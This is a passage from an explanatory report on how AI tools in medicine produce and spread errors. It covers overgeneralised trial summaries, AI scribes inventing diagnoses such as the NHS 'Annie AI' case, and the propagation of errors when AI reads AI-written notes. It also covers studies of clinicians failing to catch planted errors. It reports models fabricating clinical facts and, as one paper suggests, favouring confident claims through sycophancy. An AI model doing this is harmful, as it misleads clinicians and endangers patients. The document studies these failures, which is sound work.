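A tool can also mislead the surgeon about a sound trial. One trial compared aspirin with enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, in patients having a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis. It found that significantly more of the aspirin group had a symptomatic clot within 90 days. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as evidence that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary omits the osteoarthritis and the 90 days, so it presents a result about one group of patients as a general fact about the two drugs.

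The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion broad if it did any of three things:

- It made an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense ("lowers the risk") rather than the past ("was associated with a lower risk").
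- It recommended an action.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of these abstracts had a broad conclusion, first after a plain request and then after one that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
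| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The request for accuracy made every model except Claude worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but say the idea is untested. In Omar and colleagues' study, however, a warning made models elaborate less often on invented details, so an instruction that reduces one kind of error may worsen another.

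Newer models generally did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The paper suggests that tuning models on people's ratings, which probably causes sycophancy, may also have taught them to favour confident, broad statements over qualified ones. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

One weakness of the measure is that it treats a change of tense as seriously as a new recommendation. Medical journals usually report results in the past tense, while people discussing a trial naturally use the present. "Coffee does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats is a mild change from "did not result in significantly more". For the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt. Tense therefore seems to account for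 much of the headline rates. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some surely were.

Other changes are more serious. In a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama 3.3 70B's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The original conclusion does not mention safety, and 26 weeks is a short time to test a drug that a teenager might take for decades.

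This is amplification even though the trial was sound. The dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks are part of the finding. If a summary omits them, the doctor reads a stronger claim than the evidence supports, as with the "known pulmonary embolism". But the embolism was already an error in the chart, whereas the dulaglutide summary turned a true statement into one that may be false. A tool that retrieved only excellent trials could still make this error with every one.

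### How people treat the same papers

Clinicians without AI tools also rely on summaries, and Peters and Chin-Yee compared the two kinds of summary for sound papers. They used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

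An odds ratio of nearly five can correspond to a much smaller difference in the number of summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, the models' share would be about 68%, a little over twice as many. These experts are also a demanding standard. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, and earlier research cited in the paper found that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise too.

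For retracted papers, the comparison is much less clear. Thelwall and colleagues review work that found that researchers cite a paper less after its retraction but do not stop, and that most of the later citations are positive. Policy documents also continue to cite retracted papers, though less often. But the chatbot studies did not give the same tasks to clinicians with an ordinary search engine. A surgeon who opened the retracted trial on the journal's website would probably see the notice, but if he relied on his memory of a conference five years ago, he would be no better informed than a model without web access.

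Retracted trials also get into systematic reviews, which pool the results of all the trials on a question, and from there into clinical guidelines. In an invented example, a review pools five trials comparing a new blood thinner with an old one. Four small trials together have 400 patients on each drug, and 20 in each group develop a clot. The fifth has 600 patients on each drug, with 12 clots on the new drug and 30 on the old. The pooled result is 32 clots in 1,000 patients on the new drug and 50 in 1,000 on the old, a reduction of about a third. If a journal then retracts the fifth trial, the remaining four show no difference between the drugs.

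The review has not been retracted, and its abstract still reports the reduction. A literature tool that removed every retracted trial from its index would still find the review, and it would be reasonable to rank the review above any single trial. The surgeon would have the same problem if he found the review himself, unless he checked whether any of the five trials had been retracted.

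## What happens when AI-written text is read by another AI

A patient's chart can keep a false diagnosis in use, just as a systematic review can keep a retracted trial's result in use. Suppose the knee patient's surgeon saves the software's summary, which opens with "known pulmonary embolism", in the chart. In December the man sees an anaesthetist. An ambient scribe drafts a note from the consultation, using the recent notes for background, and includes "history of pulmonary embolism". The anaesthetist signs it. In January, after the operation, another tool uses both documents to write the discharge summary.

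In October, the word "known" was an added error. Once the surgeon saved the summary, the word became a source error for every later tool, and a faithful summary of the October document would repeat it.

This *documentation loop*, in which AI tools read text that AI tools wrote, can arise wherever a tool that drafts notes also reads earlier ones. Several products do this or plan to. Epic's AI Charting drafts notes from the conversation in the room and can also draw on the patient's complete record, according to the trade outlet HLTH (2026). Abridge (2025) announced that its hospital progress notes would use data from earlier notes, and Ambience Healthcare's *Expanding Chart Awareness Across the Ambience Intelligence Platform* describes tools that use past notes, laboratory results and imaging. These sources don't show how often a draft repeats something that another tool made up. Reading the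 chart can also prevent errors. For example, a scribe with access to the scan report could use it to correct a patient's mistaken memory of a clot.

### Training on AI-written text is a different problem

The documentation loop differs from *model collapse*, the decline in quality when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. In the loop, a false statement can move from one document to the next in a single patient's chart within an afternoon, without any change to the models. Model collapse changes the model itself, so it takes at least one round of training and can affect patients whose own charts are accurate.

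*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version of model collapse. The researchers trained a model on real clinical text and used it to generate synthetic text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic text alone, and repeated this for several generations. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. In a related test, models wrote reports on real chest X-rays. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when serious disease was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

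Two physicians also edited discharge summaries from each generation until the summaries were fit to use. They rewrote 56.8% of the text from the first generation and 87.6% from the third and fourth. Because more than half of the first-generation text needed rewriting, the model was not much use even before any collapse.

Developers are unlikely to train a medical model only on its predecessor's output, and He and colleagues found that mixing in real reports reduced the damage. Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the models report it on 95.2% of all images. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, warns that the same process could damage models trained on hospital records, but acknowledges that this is speculative and that nobody has yet observed it at scale.

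### Retelling the same text

The documentation loop is more like the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, without retraining the models. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. After ten translations into Thai and back, it was about a bus that received a fine. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion.

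Translation chains through French lost far less than those through Thai. Stricter instructions also helped, as did a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. The study used small models, and in practice no one would translate a medical note through Thai 100 times. It is useful here mainly because it shows that errors can build up even when the models never change.

A patient's chart keeps the original notes, so an AI tool writing a discharge summary in January could still check the scan report from the previous March rather than rely on earlier summaries. If the hospital's software kept only a running summary and rewrote it after every visit, the tool could not check the report, and a fact left out of one version could not be restored in the next.

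*ReLMem* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included a running summary of this kind in a test on real hospital records. A model had to predict which types of drug a patient would receive on the first day of a hospital stay. It scored 62.2 out of 100 with the full history and 19.0 with the running summary, on a measure that rewards correct drug types and penalises wrong ones.

Rewriting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The summary could hold only about 1,000 tokens, against about 35,000 for the full history, and the model had learned the task from full histories. Meng and colleagues' own method also keeps a small memory and updates it after each visit, but it stores the model's internal numbers instead of text. That method came close to the full-history score, so losses this large are not inevitable.

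### An experiment on 300 hospital stays

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested the loop more directly in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions, each for a different patient, from the critical care database MIMIC-III. The database predates AI-written notes, so they could control how much AI text each chart contained. Each of seven "reader" models then received the notes from an admission and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

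#### Adding AI summaries to the chart

In one experiment, the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote short summaries of a patient's notes so far. The researchers inserted these between the real notes until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record, which at 50% doubled its length. Since extra length alone might confuse a reader, the researchers also made versions that instead added the same amount of boilerplate or text copied from the patient's earlier notes.

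When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven AI readers wrote summaries that were less like the clinician's than when the added text was copied from human notes. The difference was small, 0.66 to 1.13 points on a 100-point measure of shared wording. When AI summaries made up half the record, an AI judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was copied from human notes. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest but consistent, and put it at about half the variation between one run of a model and the next. With smaller amounts of AI text, the accuracy ratings hardly changed.

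The researchers also had Qwen rewrite the copied human notes in its own words, and this made almost no difference. The problem was therefore the content of the AI summaries, not that a model had worded them.

With AI summaries in a quarter of the record, the main reader made about four more claims per summary. A smaller share of its claims matched the clinician's version, but the share that contradicted it barely changed, so much of the measured decline may come from true details that the clinician had chosen to leave out. Qwen had been prompted to add supporting detail rather than repeat the main problems, and a different prompt might have produced a smaller effect.

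#### Adding possible diagnoses

The other experiment is closer to the knee patient's case. Liu and colleagues use *diagnostic overcall* to mean an unsupported possible diagnosis that a tool records but a clinician would have left out. In their example, a clinician notes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, but mentions it only because the patient has asked about it many times. A tool could misread this to mean that the clinician is actively considering a recurrence.

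To create overcalls, the researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the chart. Qwen rephrased a passage from a real note, then made a second version that also mentioned the diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility. A reader model summarised the chart with each version. The diagnosis counted as propagated if it appeared in the summary of the chart that mentioned it but not in the other summary. Diagnoses were "related" if they often occur alongside the patient's main illness and "unrelated" if they rarely do.

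The main reader, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, passed on 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen is missing from the table because it judged the other models' summaries.

| Reader | Related diagnoses propagated | Unrelated diagnoses propagated | Accuracy rating on unaltered charts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
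| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two reader models with the highest accuracy ratings propagated the most overcalls, and the one with the lowest rating propagated the fewest. A model that picks up more of a chart's content may also pick up more of its errors. Six models are too few to establish this, and Llama-4-Scout does not fit the pattern.

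The wording of the overcall probably mattered too. When a different model wrote the overcalls, the main reader propagated only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. That model typically added five or six words to the note, while Qwen added 16. Overcalls of similar length propagated at similar rates, so a possible diagnosis with some explanation seems more likely to be propagated than a bare mention.

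#### How worrying the results are

The AI readers almost never turned a possible diagnosis, such as the knee patient's "possible pulmonary embolism", into a confirmed one. No reader stated the added diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of pairs. However, their instructions were to keep any hedge they found in the notes, and a hospital tool without that instruction might do worse.

The readers also may not have made a mistake. The chart listed an open possibility that nothing else in it ruled out, and the readers accurately reported it as open. A careful doctor who read the same chart might have done the same.

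Standard quality scores could not detect overcalls. The researchers compared summaries with and without an overcall in 70 ways, using different scores, readers and types of diagnosis. Only two comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, both tiny, which is fewer than the three or four that chance alone would produce. A single phrase has little effect on the score for a whole summary, so a hospital that tracked only average quality would miss these errors even if a quarter of its summaries contained them.

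A clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 24 of the main reader's pairs without knowing which summary came from the altered chart. The clinician agreed with the AI judge on 22, but considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses overcalls and most of the others reasonable given the patient's record. The 24.6% therefore probably includes some possibilities that a doctor would have been glad to see.

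Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The researchers deliberately picked a sample in which the AI judge had found propagation in half the pairs, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of the propagation rate.

A model had rewritten the passage in both versions of the chart, so the experiment does not show that an AI-written overcall spreads further than a doctor's. The emergency doctor's own "possible pulmonary embolism" might have spread just as far. The researchers also tested only one step of the loop, and no reader worked from a summary in which an earlier reader had repeated the overcall. They used only models that they could run on their own computers, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

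### False diagnoses in a London patient's record

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter from the National Health Service inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about the diagnosis. When he said he wasn't diabetic, they looked through his notes together and found AI-written summaries. Nolan (2025) reviewed his records and reported the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

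The false entry was labelled "generated by Annie AI", after a tool that Anima Health sells to GP practices for processing incoming documents. It dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it omitted this and instead recorded chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina due to coronary artery disease. It also recorded type 2 diabetes and listed medications with doses. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City".

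That address looks like placeholder text. The tool may have been unable to read the hospital's letter and produced a typical one instead, but nobody has confirmed this. Like the knee patient's invented apixaban, the doses make the diagnosis more believable.

Dr Matthew Noble, who answered Fortune's questions for the NHS, called the incident "a one-off case of human error". He said that the staff member who checked the summary had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He added that the practice's use of AI was limited and supervised, and that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review before filing. Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions.

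Noble's account may well be right, but it doesn't rule out the tool as a cause. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such slips are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. If staff have to rewrite a summary from scratch, one wrong click can save the entire fabricated version to the record.

In this case, an AI-written error entered the record and probably led to the screening letter, though Fortune could only presume the link. The case shows only part of the documentation loop, because nothing in Fortune's report suggests that a second language model was involved. Ordinary software or a member of staff could have sent the letter after finding diabetes in the record. That makes the case more relevant to most clinics, because a false diagnosis can have consequences even where no other AI tool reads it.

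Patients have found other AI-written errors since then. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports a case, collected by Healthwatch England, in which a tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had found none. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who found a made-up claim about drug use in a medical letter. A later tool that read only these documents would have no evidence that they were wrong. Such reports do not show how common the errors are.

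### When an error would spread

A rough calculation, invented here for illustration and not fitted to any hospital's data, can show what determines whether an error dies out or multiplies. Suppose that tools read each note containing the error when they write *m* later documents. A share *p* of those documents repeats the error, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the repeats before anyone saves them. Each erroneous note then produces this many new ones:

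*m* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

If the result is above 1, the error spreads, much as an infection does when each patient infects more than one other person. If it is below 1, the error tends to die out.

This example assumes that *p* is 0.25, close to the main reader's rate for related diagnoses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and that reviewers correct one repeat in five, so *c* is 0.2. If tools read each note when writing three later documents, each erroneous note leads to an average of 3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6 new ones. A hundred erroneous notes would then lead to 60 more, then 36, then about 22. If tools read each note when writing six later documents, the average is 1.2, and a hundred erroneous notes would lead to 120 more, then 144, then about 173. The tools and reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, which differ only in how often the tools reuse each note.

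The choice of model matters just as much. With six later documents and the same reviewers, the result is 1.5 at the table's highest propagation rate for related diagnoses (31.2%) and about 0.3 at the lowest (5.8%). Better review would also help. With a *p* of 0.25 and six later documents, reviewers would have to correct more than a third of the repeats to bring the result below 1.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

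- *Charts are finite.* A note from a patient's last day in hospital may feed into only one or two later documents, and tools eventually stop selecting old notes. An error could not keep multiplying in one chart forever.
- *A tool can read several copies at once.* The January discharge summary draws on both the October summary and the December note. Two mentions may be more likely to survive than one, but Liu and colleagues put each overcall in a single passage, so their rates don't show this.
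- *Corrections are not all alike.* If somebody removes the error from every earlier note, it stops spreading. If the anaesthetist deletes it only from her own draft, the October summary can still pass it on. Reviewers may also become less likely to question an error as more documents agree on it.
- *Copies differ in the harm they do.* The formula ignores this, as the propagation rate does.

The formula also applies to clinicians who copy and paste notes themselves. When a doctor pastes in a whole passage without editing it, *p* for any error in it is close to 1, higher than for any reader in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A summary that leaves out most of the chart could therefore spread fewer errors than copying does. AI tools would spread more errors if they reused each note much more often, or if reviewers caught fewer of the errors.

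*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* gives a reason to expect that reviewers would catch fewer errors in AI drafts, because AI errors may be more uniform across notes than clinicians' own and less noticeable. This is plausible, since a pasted paragraph often looks out of place and a fluent AI draft does not, but the paper argues this without measuring it.

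## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Whether an error spreads through a chart depends partly on how many of the repeats reviewers correct. The figure of one in five assumed above was invented. Hospitals, vendors and, to some extent, the law rely on clinicians to read every AI draft before signing it. *From authoring to editing*, an article about trainee doctors and ambient scribes, points out that this works only if reviewers are good at finding errors and actually do the review. It argues that the published evidence on scribes establishes neither. In experiments with other kinds of draft, correction rates vary widely. In one trial, clinicians removed more than four-fifths of one type of error but corrected barely a quarter of another.

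### Why errors get past a reviewer

To correct "known pulmonary embolism" in the summary, the knee surgeon has to doubt the phrase, open the emergency note, see the word "possible" there and edit the summary. Many reviews probably fail at the first step, because a model writes a false diagnosis in the same confident prose as a true one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes readers trust AI text too much, but found no study that tested this directly.

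The evidence is better for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram in front of them, so a surgeon who has to look for the emergency note has even more reason to accept the summary unchecked.

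Automation bias can also put patients on drugs they don't need. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The knee patient could similarly be given unnecessary drugs for a clot he never had.

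Relying on software can be reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Reviewers who distrusted everything would avoid that harm but lose the benefit, so they need some way to tell which sentences to doubt. Asking the software for explanations doesn't reliably help, because according to the same paper, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

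Even a suspicious reviewer may not have time to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. About a quarter of the notes contained an important error that survived the researchers' attempts to refute it, not counting invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record would not have to make up. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, cites a simulation in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Many doctors adopt scribes to save time, but at that rate a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

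Checking a summary against a whole chart takes longer still. Liu and colleagues had a clinician look for overcalls in only 24 pairs of summaries because the clinician had to judge each pair against the full record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, doctors are least likely to properly check summaries of the longest charts, where they most want a summary.

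### When the source agrees with the error

Opening the source exposes errors the tool added, such as the invented apixaban, but it can make an inherited error look true. Suppose the summary copies "possible pulmonary embolism" from the note, although the scan ruled it out. A surgeon who opens the note, as the hospital asks, finds the same words and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis than if he hadn't checked.

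In a hypothetical example, a summary contains 100 claims. The model made up two of them and accurately copied three outdated statements from its sources. A surgeon who compares every claim with its source removes the two made-up claims but keeps the three outdated ones. The remaining 98 claims have all passed a check, but three are false.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that every fact in the New York health system's AI summaries now links back to the original note. The links make this kind of check faster and should help clinicians catch errors that the model added, but for an inherited error, the link leads to the same error in the note.

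A reviewer needs evidence from another source to catch an inherited error. This could be the scan report, his own memory of the patient or the patient himself. The emergency doctor in Hirschtick's case learned that there had been no pulmonary embolism only by talking to the patient, and the healthy man in London had to tell the nurse that he wasn't diabetic. A reviewer who already knows the patient is more likely to notice a mistake. The doctor who treated the chest infection in March would probably recognise the embolism as an error at once, but the surgeon met the man in October and has no memory of the earlier illness.

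### Simulations with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages, each with a draft to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

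The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix each error adequately. If that percentage range gives a separate figure for each of the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and at least four others edited it without adequately fixing the error. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have wrongly counted those who edited as careful reviewers.

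The simulation included only twenty physicians, and they may have taken less care than usual because no patient could be harmed. But errors may also be harder to catch in practice if they are rarer there. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation contained an error, and a doctor who has just read 50 good drafts has less reason to suspect the next one.

#### Trained doctors with wrong advice

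For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for one group and left the other group's unaltered.

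Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The mean score was 84.9% in the group given correct advice and 73.3% in the group given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average understates the harm from wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. If the cases with wrong advice account for the whole gap, the second group's accuracy on them was about 62%, so the advice may have led doctors away from the right answer in nearly three in ten of those cases. Some doctors may never have seen the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

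Both groups in the trial could consult ChatGPT, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, describes the comparison group as "unassisted physicians". The trial therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it doesn't show whether doctors would do better without the tool. It also doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

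*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the same group, tested a way to make doctors more selective in their trust. The researchers gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the mean of ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

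The second trial used a newer model and had no group with entirely correct advice, so it does not establish that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. The confidence interval also includes a very small benefit. Still, using colour to show busy doctors where to look is practical, because it takes them far less time than checking everything.

Such a cue depends on the rating models having knowledge or evidence that could reveal the first model's error. Three models with good medical knowledge could flag a wrong diagnosis in a written case. But if they rated the knee patient's summary using the same notes, without the scan report, they would have no better evidence than the model that wrote it and could give the false embolism a green light.

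### Drafts about real patients

The most detailed evidence from actual care comes from a trial in a paediatric emergency department, reported in the October 2026 preprint *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers randomised 153 children and analysed 117 cases. In 59 cases, staff assembled the discharge documents from templates as usual. In the other 58, a model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft for clinicians to review.

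Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The numbers are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

An unsupported addition stands out to a doctor who has just treated the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it corresponds to something in the notes, but gives it the wrong name. The draft also no longer shows the original abbreviation, which might have raised a doubt.

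None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the reviewers rated as seriously consequential, even though 20 of the 44 errors of these two types remained uncorrected. This is reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Even if one in 20 such records contained a serious discrepancy, a sample of 58 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The usual documents also contained none, so the trial can't show which method is safer in this respect. Families understood their child's care equally well in both groups.

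Yesil's headline and text emphasise the missed abbreviations and describe human oversight as a safety net with holes. That is fair but incomplete, because clinicians in the trial also caught most of the model's inventions.

#### What physicians reported at Stanford

In the Stanford pilot, 11 hospital physicians received AI-drafted discharge summaries overnight and could use or ignore them. They used the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and rated 88% of them as having no potential for harm before editing. They thought one was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators reviewed it and concluded that it posed no risk.

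These ratings suggest that most of the drafts would have been harmless even if nobody had reviewed them. However, physicians can only report the errors they notice, and the errors they miss don't lower a summary's safety rating. They reported hallucinations in 2% of summaries, but if they noticed only one in three, as physicians in Biro's study did with planted errors, the real rate would be about 6%.

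Physicians' self-reports from this pilot may be unreliable. About two-thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was at most 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Physicians who misjudged something as easy to notice as the time they spent may also have misjudged how many errors they caught. The drop in their burnout scores may still be a real benefit.

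#### Drafts that nobody sends

Clinicians can also avoid an error by ignoring the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found low adoption in real-world pilots, and reported that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

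This makes Biro and colleagues' result look somewhat less alarming, since a doctor at work might have discarded some of the drafts that participants sent. But the drafts in these pilots tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so doctors may have rejected many of them for being too wordy. The usage figures don't show that the discarded drafts were the ones with errors.

### Edited drafts compared with doctors' own writing

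An edited AI draft can be imperfect and still be better than what a busy doctor would have written alone. Two studies directly compared edited AI drafts with doctors' own writing, both in experiments rather than during patient care.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 100 admissions to NYU Langone. For each admission, a resident spent ten minutes with the record and then had three minutes to edit a pair of summaries, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The residents changed 44.8% of the physicians' text and 31.5% of the model's. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and judged the model's to be more complete but to contain more confabulations, by about one point on a ten-point scale.

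The residents did not know which summary came from the model, so they can't have been deferring to a machine unless they guessed. That makes automation bias a weaker explanation, though Becker's account presents the result as a case of it and Small warned in an interview that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct. The result fits better with the idea that people edit polished text less, whoever wrote it. A simpler possibility is that the model's summaries started with more confabulations and the residents removed the same share from them as from the physicians' summaries. The published summary of the results gives no count from before the editing, so readers can't calculate a catch rate from it.

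*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past patients by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same patients. Three other physicians then rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

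| Version of the note | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.20 | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| AI draft, edited by a physician | 4.38 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| AI draft, unedited | 4.45 | 4.34 | 3.98 |

The edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes on every measure, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. But the unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones on correctness, so editing made the notes shorter and apparently a little less accurate. This is weak evidence for leaving the drafts unedited, because the three raters agreed less about correctness than about any other measure, and the differences in correctness disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first 50 cases.

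The 50 drafts contained one confabulation, a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Each physician had written up the same patient that day and might well have remembered that there was no splint, an advantage most reviewers lack. An emergency doctor who reviews a draft straight after seeing the patient has the same advantage, but the knee surgeon doesn't.

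Even so, five of the six physicians produced edited notes that were closer to the AI drafts than to the notes they had written themselves. A draft therefore seems to shape what doctors write even when they have already worked out their own version. The team that built the tool also ran the study, and the company PHI Digital Healthcare helped fund it.

In another comparison, reported by Imperial College London, twelve doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which ones GPT-4o-mini had written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, against 70% of the clinicians' summaries. The AI summaries may have been better, but doctors would also approve well-written summaries if they didn't notice the errors, so approval rates don't measure how many errors the summaries contained.

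### Which errors reviewers catch

The results look less contradictory when set out by type of error.

| Study | Error in the draft | Reviewers | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | An invented splint and dressing | Emergency physicians who had already written up the patient | 5 of 6 |
| Paediatric trial, from Yesil | Unsupported additions | The department's clinicians | 18 of 22 |
| Biro and colleagues, from PcMED Project | Factual errors and harmful omissions | Primary care physicians in a simulation | About a third |
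| Paediatric trial, from Yesil | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | The department's clinicians | 6 of 22 |

Reviewers did best when the draft described an event they knew had not happened, and worse when they had to look something up or notice that something was missing. The type of error is the most likely explanation, because the paediatric trial found both extremes of performance among the same clinicians reviewing the same drafts, but other differences between the studies could contribute.

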